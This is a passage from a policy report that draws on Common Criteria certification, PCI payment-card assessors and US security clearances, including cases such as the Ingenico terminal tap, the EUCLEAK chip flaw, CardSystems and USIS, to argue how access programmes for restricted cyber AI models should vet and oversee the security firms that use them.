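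Access programmes could hide their tests better. A small team could set up a plausible security-testing company, with a registered address, a website and a purchased reputation, and apply under its name. The vetting body and the developer would have to agree to such tests in advance without knowing which applications were false, and someone would have to switch off any access before the fake company could use it. A hundred such applications, made in several ways over a year, would give a programme a rough measure of how many attackers each party misses.

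The same tests would show whether the two parties make the same mistakes. If the vetting body and the developer each passed 10 of the 100 fake companies, and their mistakes were independent, about 1 company would get past both. If 8 got past both, the second decision would be stopping very few of the attackers who got past the first.

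## Common Criteria: licensed laboratories, certification bodies and buyers

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, from chips to databases. A private laboratory examines a product for the company that makes it, and a public body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. Access programmes for cyber models mostly lack this review of the assessor's work. Common Criteria vets products rather than people, but its roles are similar enough that these programmes can learn from its failures.

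### From security claims to a purchase

A company that wants to sell a web browser to governments first writes a security target, which sets out what the browser is supposed to protect and how. The company then chooses and pays a licensed laboratory. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the laboratory compares the company's evidence with its claims, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's report and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. A government buyer then decides whether the browser suits its needs.

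A protection profile is a standard set of requirements for one type of product. Vendors base their own security targets on it, which limits their freedom to claim very little and pass easily. The profile for browsers, for example, covers handling cookies securely and deleting browsing data. A buyer can compare two browsers certified against it because both had to meet the same requirements.

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a number from 1 to 7 that describes how strictly the laboratory examined the product and the way the vendor developed it. A higher level does not mean the product protects against more, since a product with a few narrow claims can have a higher EAL than one with many. Certificates usually remain on the official list for five years, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022).

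*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes an earlier American scheme in which the National Security Agency did the evaluations itself. A vendor needed a government sponsor, and an evaluation often took two or three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. Commercial laboratories removed that bottleneck, but they depend on vendors for their income. Murdoch and colleagues point out that a vendor will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. The certification body's review is the main protection against lenient evaluations.

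AI developers face a similar choice between slow government vetting and faster assessors paid by the applicants. Common Criteria combines private assessors with a public reviewer, but when Anthropic accepts a CREST accreditation, it relies on one organisation to set the standard and decide who meets it.

In one respect, vetting a firm is harder than vetting a product, because the firm's staff can change after the audit. A testing firm that passes in January can hire a careless tester in March, whereas smartcards of the same design should all behave like the one a laboratory took apart.

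The Ware Report, a 1970 US study that shaped later certification schemes, recommended certifying each installation as well as the design. Inspectors would check that the safeguards worked where the system was in use and that its operators followed suitable procedures. Murdoch and colleagues note that Common Criteria certifies only designs. Accreditation in penetration testing similarly covers a firm's skill, but not who will use the model or with whose permission.

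A certificate may also fail to cover the part of a product that matters most. Murdoch and colleagues describe an IBM device for protecting banks' cryptographic keys, which was certified at the highest level of a related American standard. The evaluators had examined the hardware and core software, but not the program that controlled what users could do with the keys. Bond, a co-author of the paper, found a way to extract keys through that program. Similarly, an audit of a firm's permanent testers is of little use if contractors it didn't cover will use the model.

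### Trusting another country's certificate

Repeating an evaluation in every country would be expensive, so a group of states agreed in the 2000 Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) to recognise one another's certificates up to EAL4. A state could still refuse to recognise a certificate for a particular use covered by its own laws or official rules.

In September 2012 the states' Common Criteria Management Committee decided to rely more on shared protection profiles. Its *Vision Statement* called for more standardisation so that results would be comparable and reproducible, which suggests that they had not been comparable enough. The committee also wanted to make ordinary commercial products more secure without greatly raising their price or delaying their release.

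The new agreement took effect on 8 September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by the German certification body BSI, it covers certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, which participants develop together. Other product certificates qualify only up to EAL2, with an optional addition for how the vendor fixes flaws. A collaborative profile can include checks from levels up to EAL4, as the evaluation company atsec (2014) explained. States were therefore still willing to trust a fairly demanding foreign evaluation if they had agreed beforehand what it would examine.

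Agreeing on collaborative profiles took time. Almost a year after the 2012 decision, atsec complained that it knew of none close to publication. Individual countries, especially the United States, had written their own profiles, but these served national needs. Because atsec sells evaluations, it had an interest in wide recognition, but it had also spent 18 months helping to write a profile and knew how hard the work was.

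Many vendors still pay for stricter examinations than the 2014 agreement generally recognises. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certificates refer to one another, found that half of all active certificates are at EAL4 or above and that smartcards account for 32% of all certificates. A smaller group of European states has a separate agreement that recognises higher levels.

The EU has since created its own scheme, EUCC, through a 2024 regulation. Laboratories still apply Common Criteria, and certification bodies issue certificates at two levels, "substantial" and "high" (regulation text on Glama). While the EU was drafting the rules, the industry association Eurosmart (2023) warned that national schemes would end abruptly and that recognition outside Europe was uncertain. A March 2025 CCRA paper covers how the two systems would coexist, and an overview from CSEC, the Swedish certification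 body, covers the procedures.

In the United States, the NSA runs the national scheme through the National Information Assurance Partnership, which evaluates products against published protection profiles. This experience suggests that the government could also publish the ordinary requirements for trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 without harming national security.

A credential for cyber defenders would probably be accepted abroad only on similar terms. If Portugal vetted its testing firms, an American developer would have little reason to accept the result without knowing what the vetting covered. An agreed list of checks would help the developer, and also countries that have no vetting body. According to the Common Criteria portal's *News and Events* (2025), Cyprus joined the CCRA in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant. This means that it accepts other members'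 certificates without issuing its own. A small country could likewise accept other countries' vetting of defenders without doing its own.

### Two payment terminals

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, showed how easily a criminal could tap two card terminals widely used in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought the terminals for less than $20 each. When a customer typed in a PIN, the terminal sent it unencrypted to the chip on the card, because the banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not decrypt it. The card's details travelled along the same line. On the Ingenico, a criminal could tap this line by pushing a bent paperclip through a hole inside an unprotected compartment at the back. The Dione required a needle and a 0.8 mm drill hole. With the PIN and the card details, a criminal could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card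 and withdraw cash.

Visa had approved both terminals. Its rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions. One was that planting a PIN-stealing bug would take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000. Neither terminal met any of the four. The Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation.

In November 2007, Drimer and colleagues sent a draft of their findings to the organisations involved and asked them what they would do about the terminals and the laboratories. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, ran the UK's certification body at the time.

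| Organisation | Role | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | Evaluated the Ingenico for APACS | None, because APACS would not name it |
| GCHQ | UK certification body | It had certified neither terminal and knew nothing about them |
| Visa | Card scheme that approved both terminals | None |
| APACS | Banks' association that approved the Ingenico | The evaluation had not failed, and the terminals would stay in use |
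| Verifone | Owner of the Dione brand | Referred the matter to APACS, Visa and GCHQ |
| Ingenico | Manufacturer | Did not answer the questions |

GCHQ answered that anyone may use the published standard to evaluate a product, but only a certification body can certify one. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the Ingenico, and APACS had approved it on the basis of a secret report. The public review that was supposed to keep laboratories honest had never taken place. GCHQ said it would object if somebody falsely called a product "Common Criteria Certified", but not if they called it "Common Criteria Evaluated", though few shopkeepers would have known the difference.

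APACS told the researchers that only the body running the evaluation scheme could revoke a laboratory's accreditation. For British laboratories, that body was GCHQ's information-security arm. GCHQ told the researchers to discuss the terminals with APACS or the manufacturers. APACS would not identify the country that had licensed the laboratory, so outsiders could not tell which certification body should investigate.

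APACS argued that tampering took far more effort than the researchers thought, that fraud monitoring and inspections would detect it, and that criminals had simpler methods. But the researchers had already carried out the attack on a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, for a BBC programme. Murdoch and colleagues later wrote that criminals had been attacking the Ingenico in similar ways before the study appeared. APACS also said that publishing evaluation reports would help attackers, but GCHQ told the researchers that reports on certified products have to be public.

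The laboratory may have faced an impossible task. Drimer and colleagues also describe a thin circuit board that a criminal could slip into the card slot to read the same signals, and they doubt that any small, cheap terminal could prevent this. If they are right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every terminal, and a laboratory that needs vendors' business has little reason to do that. An assessor could face the same problem if an AI developer asked it to certify that an applicant would never misuse a model.

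Bank customers bore much of the cost. When customers disputed withdrawals, banks sometimes accused them of carelessness or fraud, according to Murdoch and colleagues. Banks also cited certification in court as evidence that their systems were secure, often without disclosing the reports, so the customers' experts could not check them for gaps. If someone used a restricted cyber model in an attack, the developer could similarly cite the attacker's credentials as evidence that it had taken care. The victims could not dispute that without seeing what the assessor had checked.

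Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies pay anyone who finds a vulnerability in an evaluated product the public has to rely on: $10,000 for a product evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 for one evaluated at EAL4. A certification body would then lose money whenever a laboratory it had licensed was careless, which would give it a reason to discipline the laboratory. This would be harder to apply to defenders, because an outsider can buy a terminal and take it apart but cannot lawfully investigate a testing firm that way. A scheme could still reward people who report that an approved firm lacks controls it claimed to have, such as background checks.

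### About 80 evaluations and one flaw

A certification body reviewed the evaluations of Infineon's security chips, yet a serious flaw went undetected for about 14 years. The chips store secret keys in products such as electronic passports and the YubiKey 5, which is the general kind of hardware key that OpenAI requires from individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue.

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed that somebody who got hold of a YubiKey 5 for a few minutes could collect enough information to copy it. The device proves its identity by signing messages with a secret number *d*. For each signature it also picks a new random number *k* and calculates

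*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Here *h* is a short digest of the message, *r* is a published number derived from *k*, and *N* is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can rearrange the equation to find the secret: *d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*.

The chip used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a method based on repeated division, to compute *k*⁻¹. The time each step took depended on the numbers involved, and Roche measured the differences with a small probe that picked up the chip's electromagnetic signals. Infineon had tried to disguise *k* by multiplying it by another random number, but that number was short enough for an attacker to find by trying the possibilities.

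Between 2010 and 2024 the chips and the flawed part of their software went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at the top two of the five levels of vulnerability analysis. The laboratories had access to the source code, whereas Roche had to infer how the software worked from the signals.

If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. So either each evaluation had a much smaller chance of finding it, or the evaluators made correlated errors. Roche's account suggests that they shared an assumption that the extended Euclidean algorithm was safe. He knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm, and he quotes a 2020 paper that described it as "considered safe". A careful laboratory that believed this would have looked for flaws elsewhere.

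Many of the evaluations also overlapped, because they covered successive versions of the same chips and software. Roche's list for one older chip family contains only BSI certificates. Evaluators may have relied on earlier results for parts that had not changed.

Other manufacturers built certified products on top of Infineon's. A Feitian smartcard, for example, had its own EAL5+ certificate and used an Infineon chip and software. *Chain of trust* notes that the German and Dutch certification bodies require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months. That keeps the evidence recent, but it would not have exposed this flaw if the new evaluators made the same assumption as the earlier ones.

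If assessors all trust any company that has certified testers, they would likewise all miss criminals who had bought such a company. Adding one reviewer who questions that trust and looks into the company's owners would be more useful than adding several who share it. Roche was that kind of reviewer, working on the problem on and off over two years, outside the certification process and without a deadline or client.

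Roche advises people to keep using their hardware keys despite the flaw, because the keys protect against fake sign-in pages, which are a much more common danger. An attacker needs the device itself, expensive equipment and considerable skill, and may also need the owner's password. Roche's equipment for the YubiKey cost about €40,000, although he was confident a €10,000 setup with a cheaper oscilloscope would have been enough.

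Unlike with the terminals, people also knew whom to tell. In April 2024 Roche informed Infineon, the affected manufacturers, BSI and the French certification body. Infineon confirmed in July that it had a working patch. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK: More products vulnerable to cloning attack*, BSI later issued new certificates for three patched Infineon chips and was still analysing other products.

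### Whether certification bodies correct the laboratories

GCHQ told Drimer and colleagues that a certification body takes part directly in each evaluation and makes sure the laboratory has tested for the right vulnerabilities. The UK's national accreditation service also audits the laboratories and the certification body itself. GCHQ's view is that these checks prevent laboratories from competing to be the most lenient.

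GCHQ gave one example, plausible but hypothetical, of how a certification body would step in. Drimer and colleagues had criticised a protection profile for cash machines in which the manufacturers who wrote it said they had "elected not to include any security policy". GCHQ replied that, as far as it knew, no product had ever used that profile, and that a certification body would have insisted on a proper policy before any evaluation.

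Laboratories can lose their licences, but Murdoch and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they knew of no case in which one had. They also reported that laboratories with high standards complained that those standards lost them business. Drimer and colleagues suspected that agencies feared that removing a licence would undermine confidence in the system or drive evaluation work abroad. GCHQ considered removal a last resort and argued that the lack of removals could equally mean that gentler methods were working.

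The lack of removals fits either explanation. Better evidence would be how many reports certification bodies send back, and to which laboratories, but GCHQ did not give those figures. GCHQ would have a strong case if certifiers returned one report in five and the laboratories then improved, but the review would look like a formality if they returned hardly any, especially after a flaw had got through about 80 evaluations. A body that accredits cyber defenders could publish the equivalent figure, the share of firms that fail an audit or have to correct something before they pass.

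Common Criteria at least makes its certificates public. Roche could work out, largely from public documents, which chips the flaw affected, how often laboratories had evaluated them and which body had certified them. Nobody could do that for the Ingenico terminal, nor could anyone outside the government and the companies do it today for the trusted partners under Executive Order 14409.

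## PCI qualified assessors: who pays, who signs and who is blamed

Shops and payment firms that handle card numbers hire private assessors to inspect their security, but no government body reviews the result. Card companies charge large sums after thieves steal card data, so past breaches show fairly clearly who pays when an assessor passes a firm that turns out to be insecure.

### From the standard to the fine

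The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has twelve requirements for protecting card data, which cover matters such as stored data and security testing. Several organisations share the work of applying it:

- The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard and qualifies the companies that may assess others against it, called Qualified Security Assessors.
- The merchant hires and pays one of these companies. So does a processor, a firm that handles card transactions on a bank's behalf.
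- The assessor inspects the firm and signs a report on compliance.
- The merchant's bank connects the merchant to the card networks and answers to the card companies for its security.
- Visa, MasterCard and the other card brands require the assessments and penalise the bank when something goes wrong.

The US Federal Trade Commission wrote in 2016 that businesses need an assessment if they process more than a million card transactions a year. The assessor is the vetting body in this system. The card brands and the bank are the release authority, because a firm can't take card payments without them. The PCI Security Standards Council supervises assessors but plays no part in enforcing compliance, as its technology chief explained in *Council CTO on Verizon’s 2018 Payment Security Report*.

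Penalties pass from one party to the next by contract. After thieves breached the systems of Jetro, a food wholesaler, MasterCard collected about $6 million from Jetro's bank, PNC, which recovered the money from Jetro. Jetro sued MasterCard, arguing that it had taken over PNC's right to contest the charges. Ropes & Gray's *New York Supreme Court Rules That Merchant Lacks Standing to Sue MasterCard* (2016) reports that a New York trial court dismissed the case. Jetro therefore couldn't challenge the cost it bore, and PNC, which dealt with MasterCard, had little reason to because it had already recovered its money.

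### What the report covers

An assessor looks at a sample of a firm's sites, devices and systems. Verizon employs assessors and also investigates breaches. According to Digital Transactions, it wrote in 2015 that passing an assessment proves only that the firm could "demonstrate compliance at that moment" for that sample.

A sample can easily miss a local problem. If ten of a chain's 1,000 shops have insecure card readers, an assessor who visits 20 shops at random will miss all ten about 82% of the time. Even a perfect inspection can go out of date within a week if someone changes a firewall setting or installs new software on the tills.

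An assessment of a cyber model's users would have the same limits, since an assessor might interview only four of a firm's twelve testers.

### CardSystems and a report Visa had once refused

CardSystems processed card payments for banks. In January 2004 Merrick Bank, which served about 125,000 merchants, agreed to use CardSystems on condition that it met the rules of Visa's security programme, a forerunner of PCI DSS. Visa had rejected a report on CardSystems from the assessor Cable & Wireless the month before, according to the timeline of Merrick's allegations in The Green Sheet's *Will Merrick's lawsuit affect PCI auditors?* (2009). Savvis, a technology company, then bought Cable & Wireless and took over the assessment. In June 2004 it recommended that Visa list CardSystems as being in "Full Compliance". Visa did so, and Merrick let CardSystems start work.

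According to Merrick's complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona in *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al* (2010), CardSystems told Merrick in May 2005 that hackers had broken in. The complaint says investigators estimated that the hackers might have obtained as many as 40 million card numbers. It says they also reported that CardSystems had been keeping unencrypted card data on its servers for more than five years, which means the problem existed before Savvis signed. Merrick also told the court that Cable & Wireless had spent only one day in Arizona, where CardSystems had its computers, and that Savvis hadn't gone there for the 2004 report. If that is true, it would help explain how an assessor could miss the stored data.

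Merrick said it paid $16 million in penalties to the card brands. American Banker's *Merrick Suit Against Savvis Advances* reported that Merrick couldn't expect much from CardSystems, because the company that bought the processor for $47 million had since gone out of business. Merrick sued the assessor in May 2008. Another payment firm sued Merrick for $60 million over the breach, and *Merrick Exits $60M Credit Card Data Breach Suit* (Palmer, 2011) reported that the two sides resolved that suit in 2011.

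Four months later, the Arizona court threw out similar negligence claims against Savvis in *Cumis Insurance Society Inc v. Merrick Bank Corporation et al* (2008). Cumis, which insures credit unions, had paid out millions of dollars for fraud on its clients' cards. Under Arizona law, an assessor that carelessly gives false information is liable only to the people it meant to guide, or to a limited group of them. Cumis's clients did not qualify because they were no different from everyone else in the Visa and MasterCard systems. Cumis could still pursue a claim under California's unfair-competition law, but only to recover fees that Savvis had earned.

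Merrick did better, as the same judge ruled in January 2010 that its suit could continue. Savvis had argued that it did not write its report for Merrick, because every page was marked "CONFIDENTIAL" and "Not for redistribution". But Merrick said that it was one of only seven banks seeking to work with CardSystems and that it had been waiting for this certification, and the judge found that this was enough. The ruling did not decide whether Savvis had been careless, and neither decision held it liable.

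A small group of banks might therefore have had a claim against the assessor, while the card issuers that absorbed much of the fraud did not. Victims of an attack with a restricted cyber model would be even further removed from the assessor, because they would have no connection with the access programme.

Lawyers expected the case to change how assessors work. Navetta (2009), in *Merrick Bank v. Savvis*, predicted that if Savvis lost, assessors would have to buy more insurance, face closer scrutiny and charge more, much as accountants do. Theodore Monroe, a payments lawyer, told The Green Sheet that the long-term concern was assessors "rubber-stamping the client and taking their check". He thought that if Merrick lost, banks would start asking for contracts that let them sue.

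### Heartland stays in business

Heartland Payment Systems, then the sixth-largest card processor in the United States, passed its PCI assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that intruders had broken in. They had taken enough data to make duplicate cards.

Visa removed Heartland from its public list of compliant companies until another assessment cleared it. According to Electronic Payments International, Visa still let Heartland process payments under strict conditions, with a probation period to follow. Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009) reports that Visa put Heartland back on the list on 4 May.

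Being off the list hurt Heartland. *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant* (2009) reports that Heartland sent legal warnings to competitors it believed were telling its customers they would face fines for staying. Heartland also agreed to pay up to $60 million to the banks that had issued the stolen Visa cards (Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*). MasterCard also fined Heartland, partly because it believed Heartland had not acted properly after learning of a possible breach, which Heartland disputed (IT Pro's *Mastercard issued Heartland with heavy fine for ‘failure’*). Some credit unions and banks wanted more than the settlements gave them and sued the two banks that had connected Heartland to the card networks, but a federal court dismissed the two banks they had sued from the case (American Banker's *Banks Dismissed From Heartland Breach Suit*).

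Visa's settlement and MasterCard's fine fell on Heartland, not on the assessor that had passed it. By the card companies' account, this was fair because Heartland had stopped complying sometime after the assessment.

### Target and a lawsuit that lasted a week

In late 2013, thieves stole 40 million card numbers from Target, a large US retailer. Two months earlier, the security company Trustwave had told Target that the retailer met the card industry's standards, according to Fox Business's *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*.

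On 24 March 2014 Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave. American Banker's *N.Y. Bank Drops Lawsuit Against Target and Trustwave* reports that they wanted at least $5 million for the cost of cancelling and replacing cards. About a week later both banks withdrew without giving a reason, according to Digital Transactions' *Banks That Sued Trustwave and Target Have Second Thoughts and Withdraw Lawsuit*. They kept the right to sue again.

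In this suit, no court examined what Trustwave had checked or what had failed at Target, and the banks recovered nothing from Trustwave. The banks also alleged in their complaint that Trustwave monitored Target. If so, Trustwave was assessing a customer that also paid it for other security work, and it might have lost both contracts if it had written a harsh report.

### Was any breached company compliant?

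The card industry responds to cases like these by saying that the companies had not been following the standard. *Pointer*, by the blogger Dissent (2009), quotes a 2009 Visa statement that, according to investigations of past breaches, "no compromised entity has actually been in full compliance" when its breach occurred. Verizon made the same claim in 2017 about every card breach it had investigated.

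The claim may well be true, but it is hard to see what could disprove it. An assessor checks a sample, usually without knowing of any particular fault. An investigator who arrives after a breach knows that someone got in and can follow the intruder's path to look for an unmet requirement. Because there are twelve broad requirements, the investigator usually finds one. Early in 2009 *Three processors breached* asked the Council whether a company could ever count as compliant if its firewall had failed to protect card data. By late March it had received only an automatic reply.

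This way of judging compliance protects the standard. If thieves rob a company that met every requirement, the requirements must be too weak and the Council has to strengthen them, but if the company missed one, the card brands can blame the company and leave the standard alone. The Philadelphia Fed's *Heartland Payment Systems* (2010) explains that Heartland responded to its breach by supporting end-to-end encryption, which would better protect card data moving between companies. This was an argument for changing the requirements, but Visa answered that complying with the existing ones remained the best protection.

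It also moves the blame to the merchant or processor. A company that has lost its compliant status has broken its agreement with its bank, so the bank can pass on the card brands' penalties. The assessor can usually say that the problem arose after its visit. Jetro's failed lawsuit shows how little a merchant can do to dispute this.

The card companies can fairly reply that many companies let their security slip after passing. Verizon's figures come from interim assessments, which companies undergo between their annual ones. Verizon (2015) announced that 80% of companies had failed in its 2015 report. Full compliance then rose to 48.4% in 2015 and 55.4% in 2016, according to a later Verizon release. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports that by 2019 it had fallen to 27.9%, the third annual decline in a row. If most companies fall out of compliance within months, we should expect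 investigators to find breached companies out of compliance too.

These figures have weaknesses. The early reports rely on Verizon's own assessors, according to Inside Privacy's *Verizon Report Concludes That Industry’s Compliance With PCI Standards Remains Low*, so they describe Verizon's clients, not all merchants. Verizon also sells assessments, so it benefits if people believe that compliance prevents breaches. And a company can fail an assessment by missing one minor control.

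The figures also make the industry's claim less impressive. Suppose that compliance gave no protection and that 20% of companies complied at any time. There would still be about an 11% chance that ten breaches in a row all hit non-compliant companies. If 55.4% complied, the chance would be less than 2% for even five breaches. Luck is therefore a poor explanation if Verizon investigated many breaches in the years when compliance was higher. Compliance may protect companies, or investigators may look harder than assessors do.

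One could test the industry's claim by sending the same investigators to breached and unbreached companies without telling them which were which. If they found unmet requirements at almost every company, the claim would mean very little. Verizon found that breached companies did worse on ten of the twelve requirements. This is more informative than a pass or fail, but the difference could also reflect a more thorough search of the breached companies.

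A later lapse in compliance can't explain the CardSystems case. If the investigators were right about the five years of stored data, the company did not meet Visa's rules on the day Savvis said it did. Visa could truthfully say that CardSystems was not compliant when the hackers got in, but by the same evidence Visa's own list had been wrong for almost a year. A statement about compliance at the time of a breach doesn't distinguish a wrong report from a later lapse, although the assessor is to blame for the wrong report and probably not for the lapse.

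### The Federal Trade Commission asks nine assessors

In March 2016 the FTC gave nine assessors, including Mandiant and PricewaterhouseCoopers, 45 days to explain how they worked. The Council listed 346 assessors at the time (Dissent, 2016, *FTC To Study Credit Card Industry Data Security Auditing*).

The FTC asked PCI assessment companies how they bid for and staffed assessments, and what share of clients they passed (Data Protection Report, *FTC orders PCI DSS compliance reports*, 2016). It also asked how much they earned from assessments (Alston & Bird, *FTC Announces Study of PCI DSS Assessment Companies*) and how they handled conflicts of interest when they sold the same client other services (Veltsos, 2016). An assessor that bids low, sends junior staff and passes 99% of its clients deserves a closer look, particularly if it also sells them the products it inspects.

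The FTC had a practical reason to care about the assessors' work because it was relying on them itself. Its settlement with the hotel company Wyndham required Wyndham to comply with PCI DSS and have independent audits every year, as Francis notes in a legal commentary on the orders. The FTC said it would use the answers to study the state of PCI assessments.

A pass rate is hard to interpret alone. A high rate is good news if companies prepared well or fixed problems before the assessor signed. Comparing the pass rates of different assessors for similar clients would be more useful.

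### How the Council disciplines assessors

The Council started a quality programme for assessors in November 2008, according to ATM Marketplace's *PCI Security Standards Council launches quality-assurance program* (2008). Each assessor is reviewed every year or two and must send the Council copies of its reports with sensitive details blacked out. Bob Russo, the Council's general manager, told SC Magazine that reviewers examine how assessors write reports and collect evidence, to make sure the assessors aren't rubber-stamping.

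If the Council finds problems, it can put an assessor into remediation, a period in which the company must correct its methods. By 2011 several companies had gone through remediation, and others had left the programme voluntarily. Dark Reading's *PCI QSA Status Revocation* reports that in August of that year the Council revoked the status of an assessor called CSO, which hadn't corrected its faults to the Council's satisfaction. As a milder penalty, the Council can exclude a company from its associate-assessor programme for at least a year while letting it carry on with other assessments, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Can PCI SSC revoke a QSA Company's eligibility*.

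This is more than Murdoch and colleagues could report of Common Criteria in 2012, when they knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. But reading a report is a limited check. A reviewer might notice that an assessor had collected no evidence about stored card data. If the assessor wrote that it had looked and found none, the reviewer could not tell that the data were there. The Gujarat experiment had a stronger check, because somebody went back to the plant and measured again.

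The Council's principles also leave some doubt about whom assessors serve. The first of eight principles in its *QSA Remediation Statement* is to "uphold the best interest of the assessor client". A merchant's short-term interest may be to pass cheaply, although an honest report serves it better in the long term because the merchant will bear the penalties after a breach. The banks and cardholders who depend on the report are not the client.

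### What an AI developer could copy and what it should avoid

Visa's public list would be worth copying. Anyone could look up whether a processor was compliant, and Visa marked Heartland as under review before removing it. A developer could keep a similar list of accredited assessors, and perhaps of approved firms, though a list of firms would also show thieves which ones to target. Visa also set a good example as a release authority when it refused the first CardSystems report, because it treated the credential as advisory. But the refusal achieved little if the next assessor could satisfy Visa without visiting the site.

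A large customer can be hard to penalize when others depend on it. Visa let Heartland keep processing payments, probably because cutting off one of the country's biggest processors would have disrupted a great many shops that had done nothing wrong. An AI developer is freer to suspend a security firm's access quickly while it investigates, because a firm that loses a restricted model for a month can usually fall back on an ordinary one.

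The developer should be most careful about judging compliance after the fact. Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to attest to six controls, including replacing API keys every seven days. Over a year, almost any firm will miss a deadline once. If someone then steals the firm's access by bribing an employee, Anthropic could truthfully say that the firm broke its promises, even though the late replacement had nothing to do with the theft.

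To avoid this, a developer could agree in advance that an outside investigator will establish whether an unmet control contributed to the misuse and, if so, whether it was already unmet when the assessor signed. On Merrick's account of the facts, Savvis's report would have failed that test. A fault that appeared later would be the firm's responsibility, or the developer's if the developer's monitoring should have caught it. If a firm had met every requirement and somebody still misused its access, the developer would have to change the requirements. The firm should also be able to contest the findings, which Jetro could not do.

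Some lapses can be caught without waiting months for the next assessment. Card companies couldn't watch the inside of a merchant's network between assessments, but a developer runs the service that its customers sign in to. It can refuse an expired key or an unapproved network address on the day it appears, and leave the assessor to verify what software can't, such as background checks and clients' consent to tests.

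The assessor should also address its report to the developer and should not forbid others to rely on it. Savvis could argue that it had written only for CardSystems and Visa, even though a bank was waiting for the result before letting CardSystems process any payments. An assessor that addressed its report to the developer would find it much harder to claim later that it never expected the developer to act on it.

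## Government security clearances: investigation, adjudication and access

A US security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information but doesn't by itself give them access to it. Someone with a Top Secret clearance still can't read a Top Secret document unless the office holding it agrees that their work requires it. Of the systems described here, this one separates vetting from release most clearly.

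### Three steps before anyone opens a file

| Step | Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | What has this person done, and who are their contacts? | Government or contract investigators |
| Adjudication | Do those facts make the person eligible? | Government adjudicators |
| Access | Does this person's work require this information? | The office that holds the information |

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire. Investigators check it against police, credit and other records, and for higher clearances they also interview people such as employers and colleagues. Adjudicators then apply thirteen published guidelines, which cover matters such as debts, drug use, criminal conduct and foreign ties. They consider the person's whole history, so an old bankruptcy does not necessarily disqualify them. But adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security,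 so the government knowingly refuses some people it should clear to avoid clearing people it should refuse.

The same agency often carries out both the investigation and the adjudication. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, does about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, GAO. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) says the agency is also responsible for 85% of the government's clearance decisions. The separation is instead between DCSA, which vets people, and the office that holds the files, which decides whether to release them. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, counts defence personnel who are eligible and have access separately from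 those who are eligible but have no access.

Access to classified information requires joint approval, since either the agency that grants the clearance or the office that holds the information can keep a person out. But they check different things. The office holding a file on submarines checks whether an analyst works on submarines, and usually assumes that a cleared analyst is honest. A spy who deceives the clearance investigators has therefore passed the only serious check on honesty. The office's check, which officials call need-to-know, mainly limits how much the spy can then see.

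### Paying investigators by the case

In 1996 the government turned the investigations office of its personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), into a private company, US Investigations Services (USIS). OPM then hired USIS to do the fieldwork. The people under investigation neither chose nor paid USIS, so it had no reason to please them, unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat or the assessors that merchants hire.

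USIS had a different, financial reason to cut corners. According to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014), OPM paid it between $95 and $2,500 for each completed case, with about 90% of the fee due when USIS submitted the case. OPM also paid annual bonuses for timeliness, quality and management, which totaled $11.7 million for 2008 to 2010. The contract required a USIS reviewer to check every investigator's report before submission, but sending a report back for more work delayed the payment.

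The Justice Department alleged that from March 2008 to September 2012, USIS submitted at least 665,000 investigations as complete without reviewing every report in them. These made up about 40% of its investigations in that period. USIS allegedly used software to mark reports as reviewed in bulk. After one such session in April 2010, an employee wrote to his managers that he had "flushed everything like a dead goldfish". Investigators may well have done the fieldwork in many of these cases.

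OPM's own final review should have caught this, but under a separate contract, USIS carried out that review for some cases, including its own. According to the complaint, USIS staff used information from that work to predict which types of case federal employees would review, and made sure to check those. They also stopped the practice while auditors were on site. According to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014), OPM noticed in April 2011 that four employees had released 13,113 reports in one week. USIS blamed software problems, and the alleged scheme continued for another 17 months.

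Blake Percival, a USIS manager, said the company fired him for refusing to take part. He sued under a law that lets whistleblowers bring fraud claims on the government's behalf, and the Justice Department joined the suit. In August 2015, USIS and its parent company, both already in bankruptcy, settled by giving up at least $30 million that they claimed OPM owed them. The Justice Department noted that liability had not been determined.

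It is unclear how many unsuitable people got through. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Review of Questionable Background Investigations* (2018) re-examined 76 of the cases, all involving Internal Revenue Service (IRS) staff, and searched public records. The search generally found nothing damaging that USIS had failed to report. This is mildly reassuring, but public records don't include what a former colleague would have said in an interview. The sample was also small. If 2% of such cases involved something serious that went unreported, a sample of 76 would still have about a one-in-five chance of including none of them.

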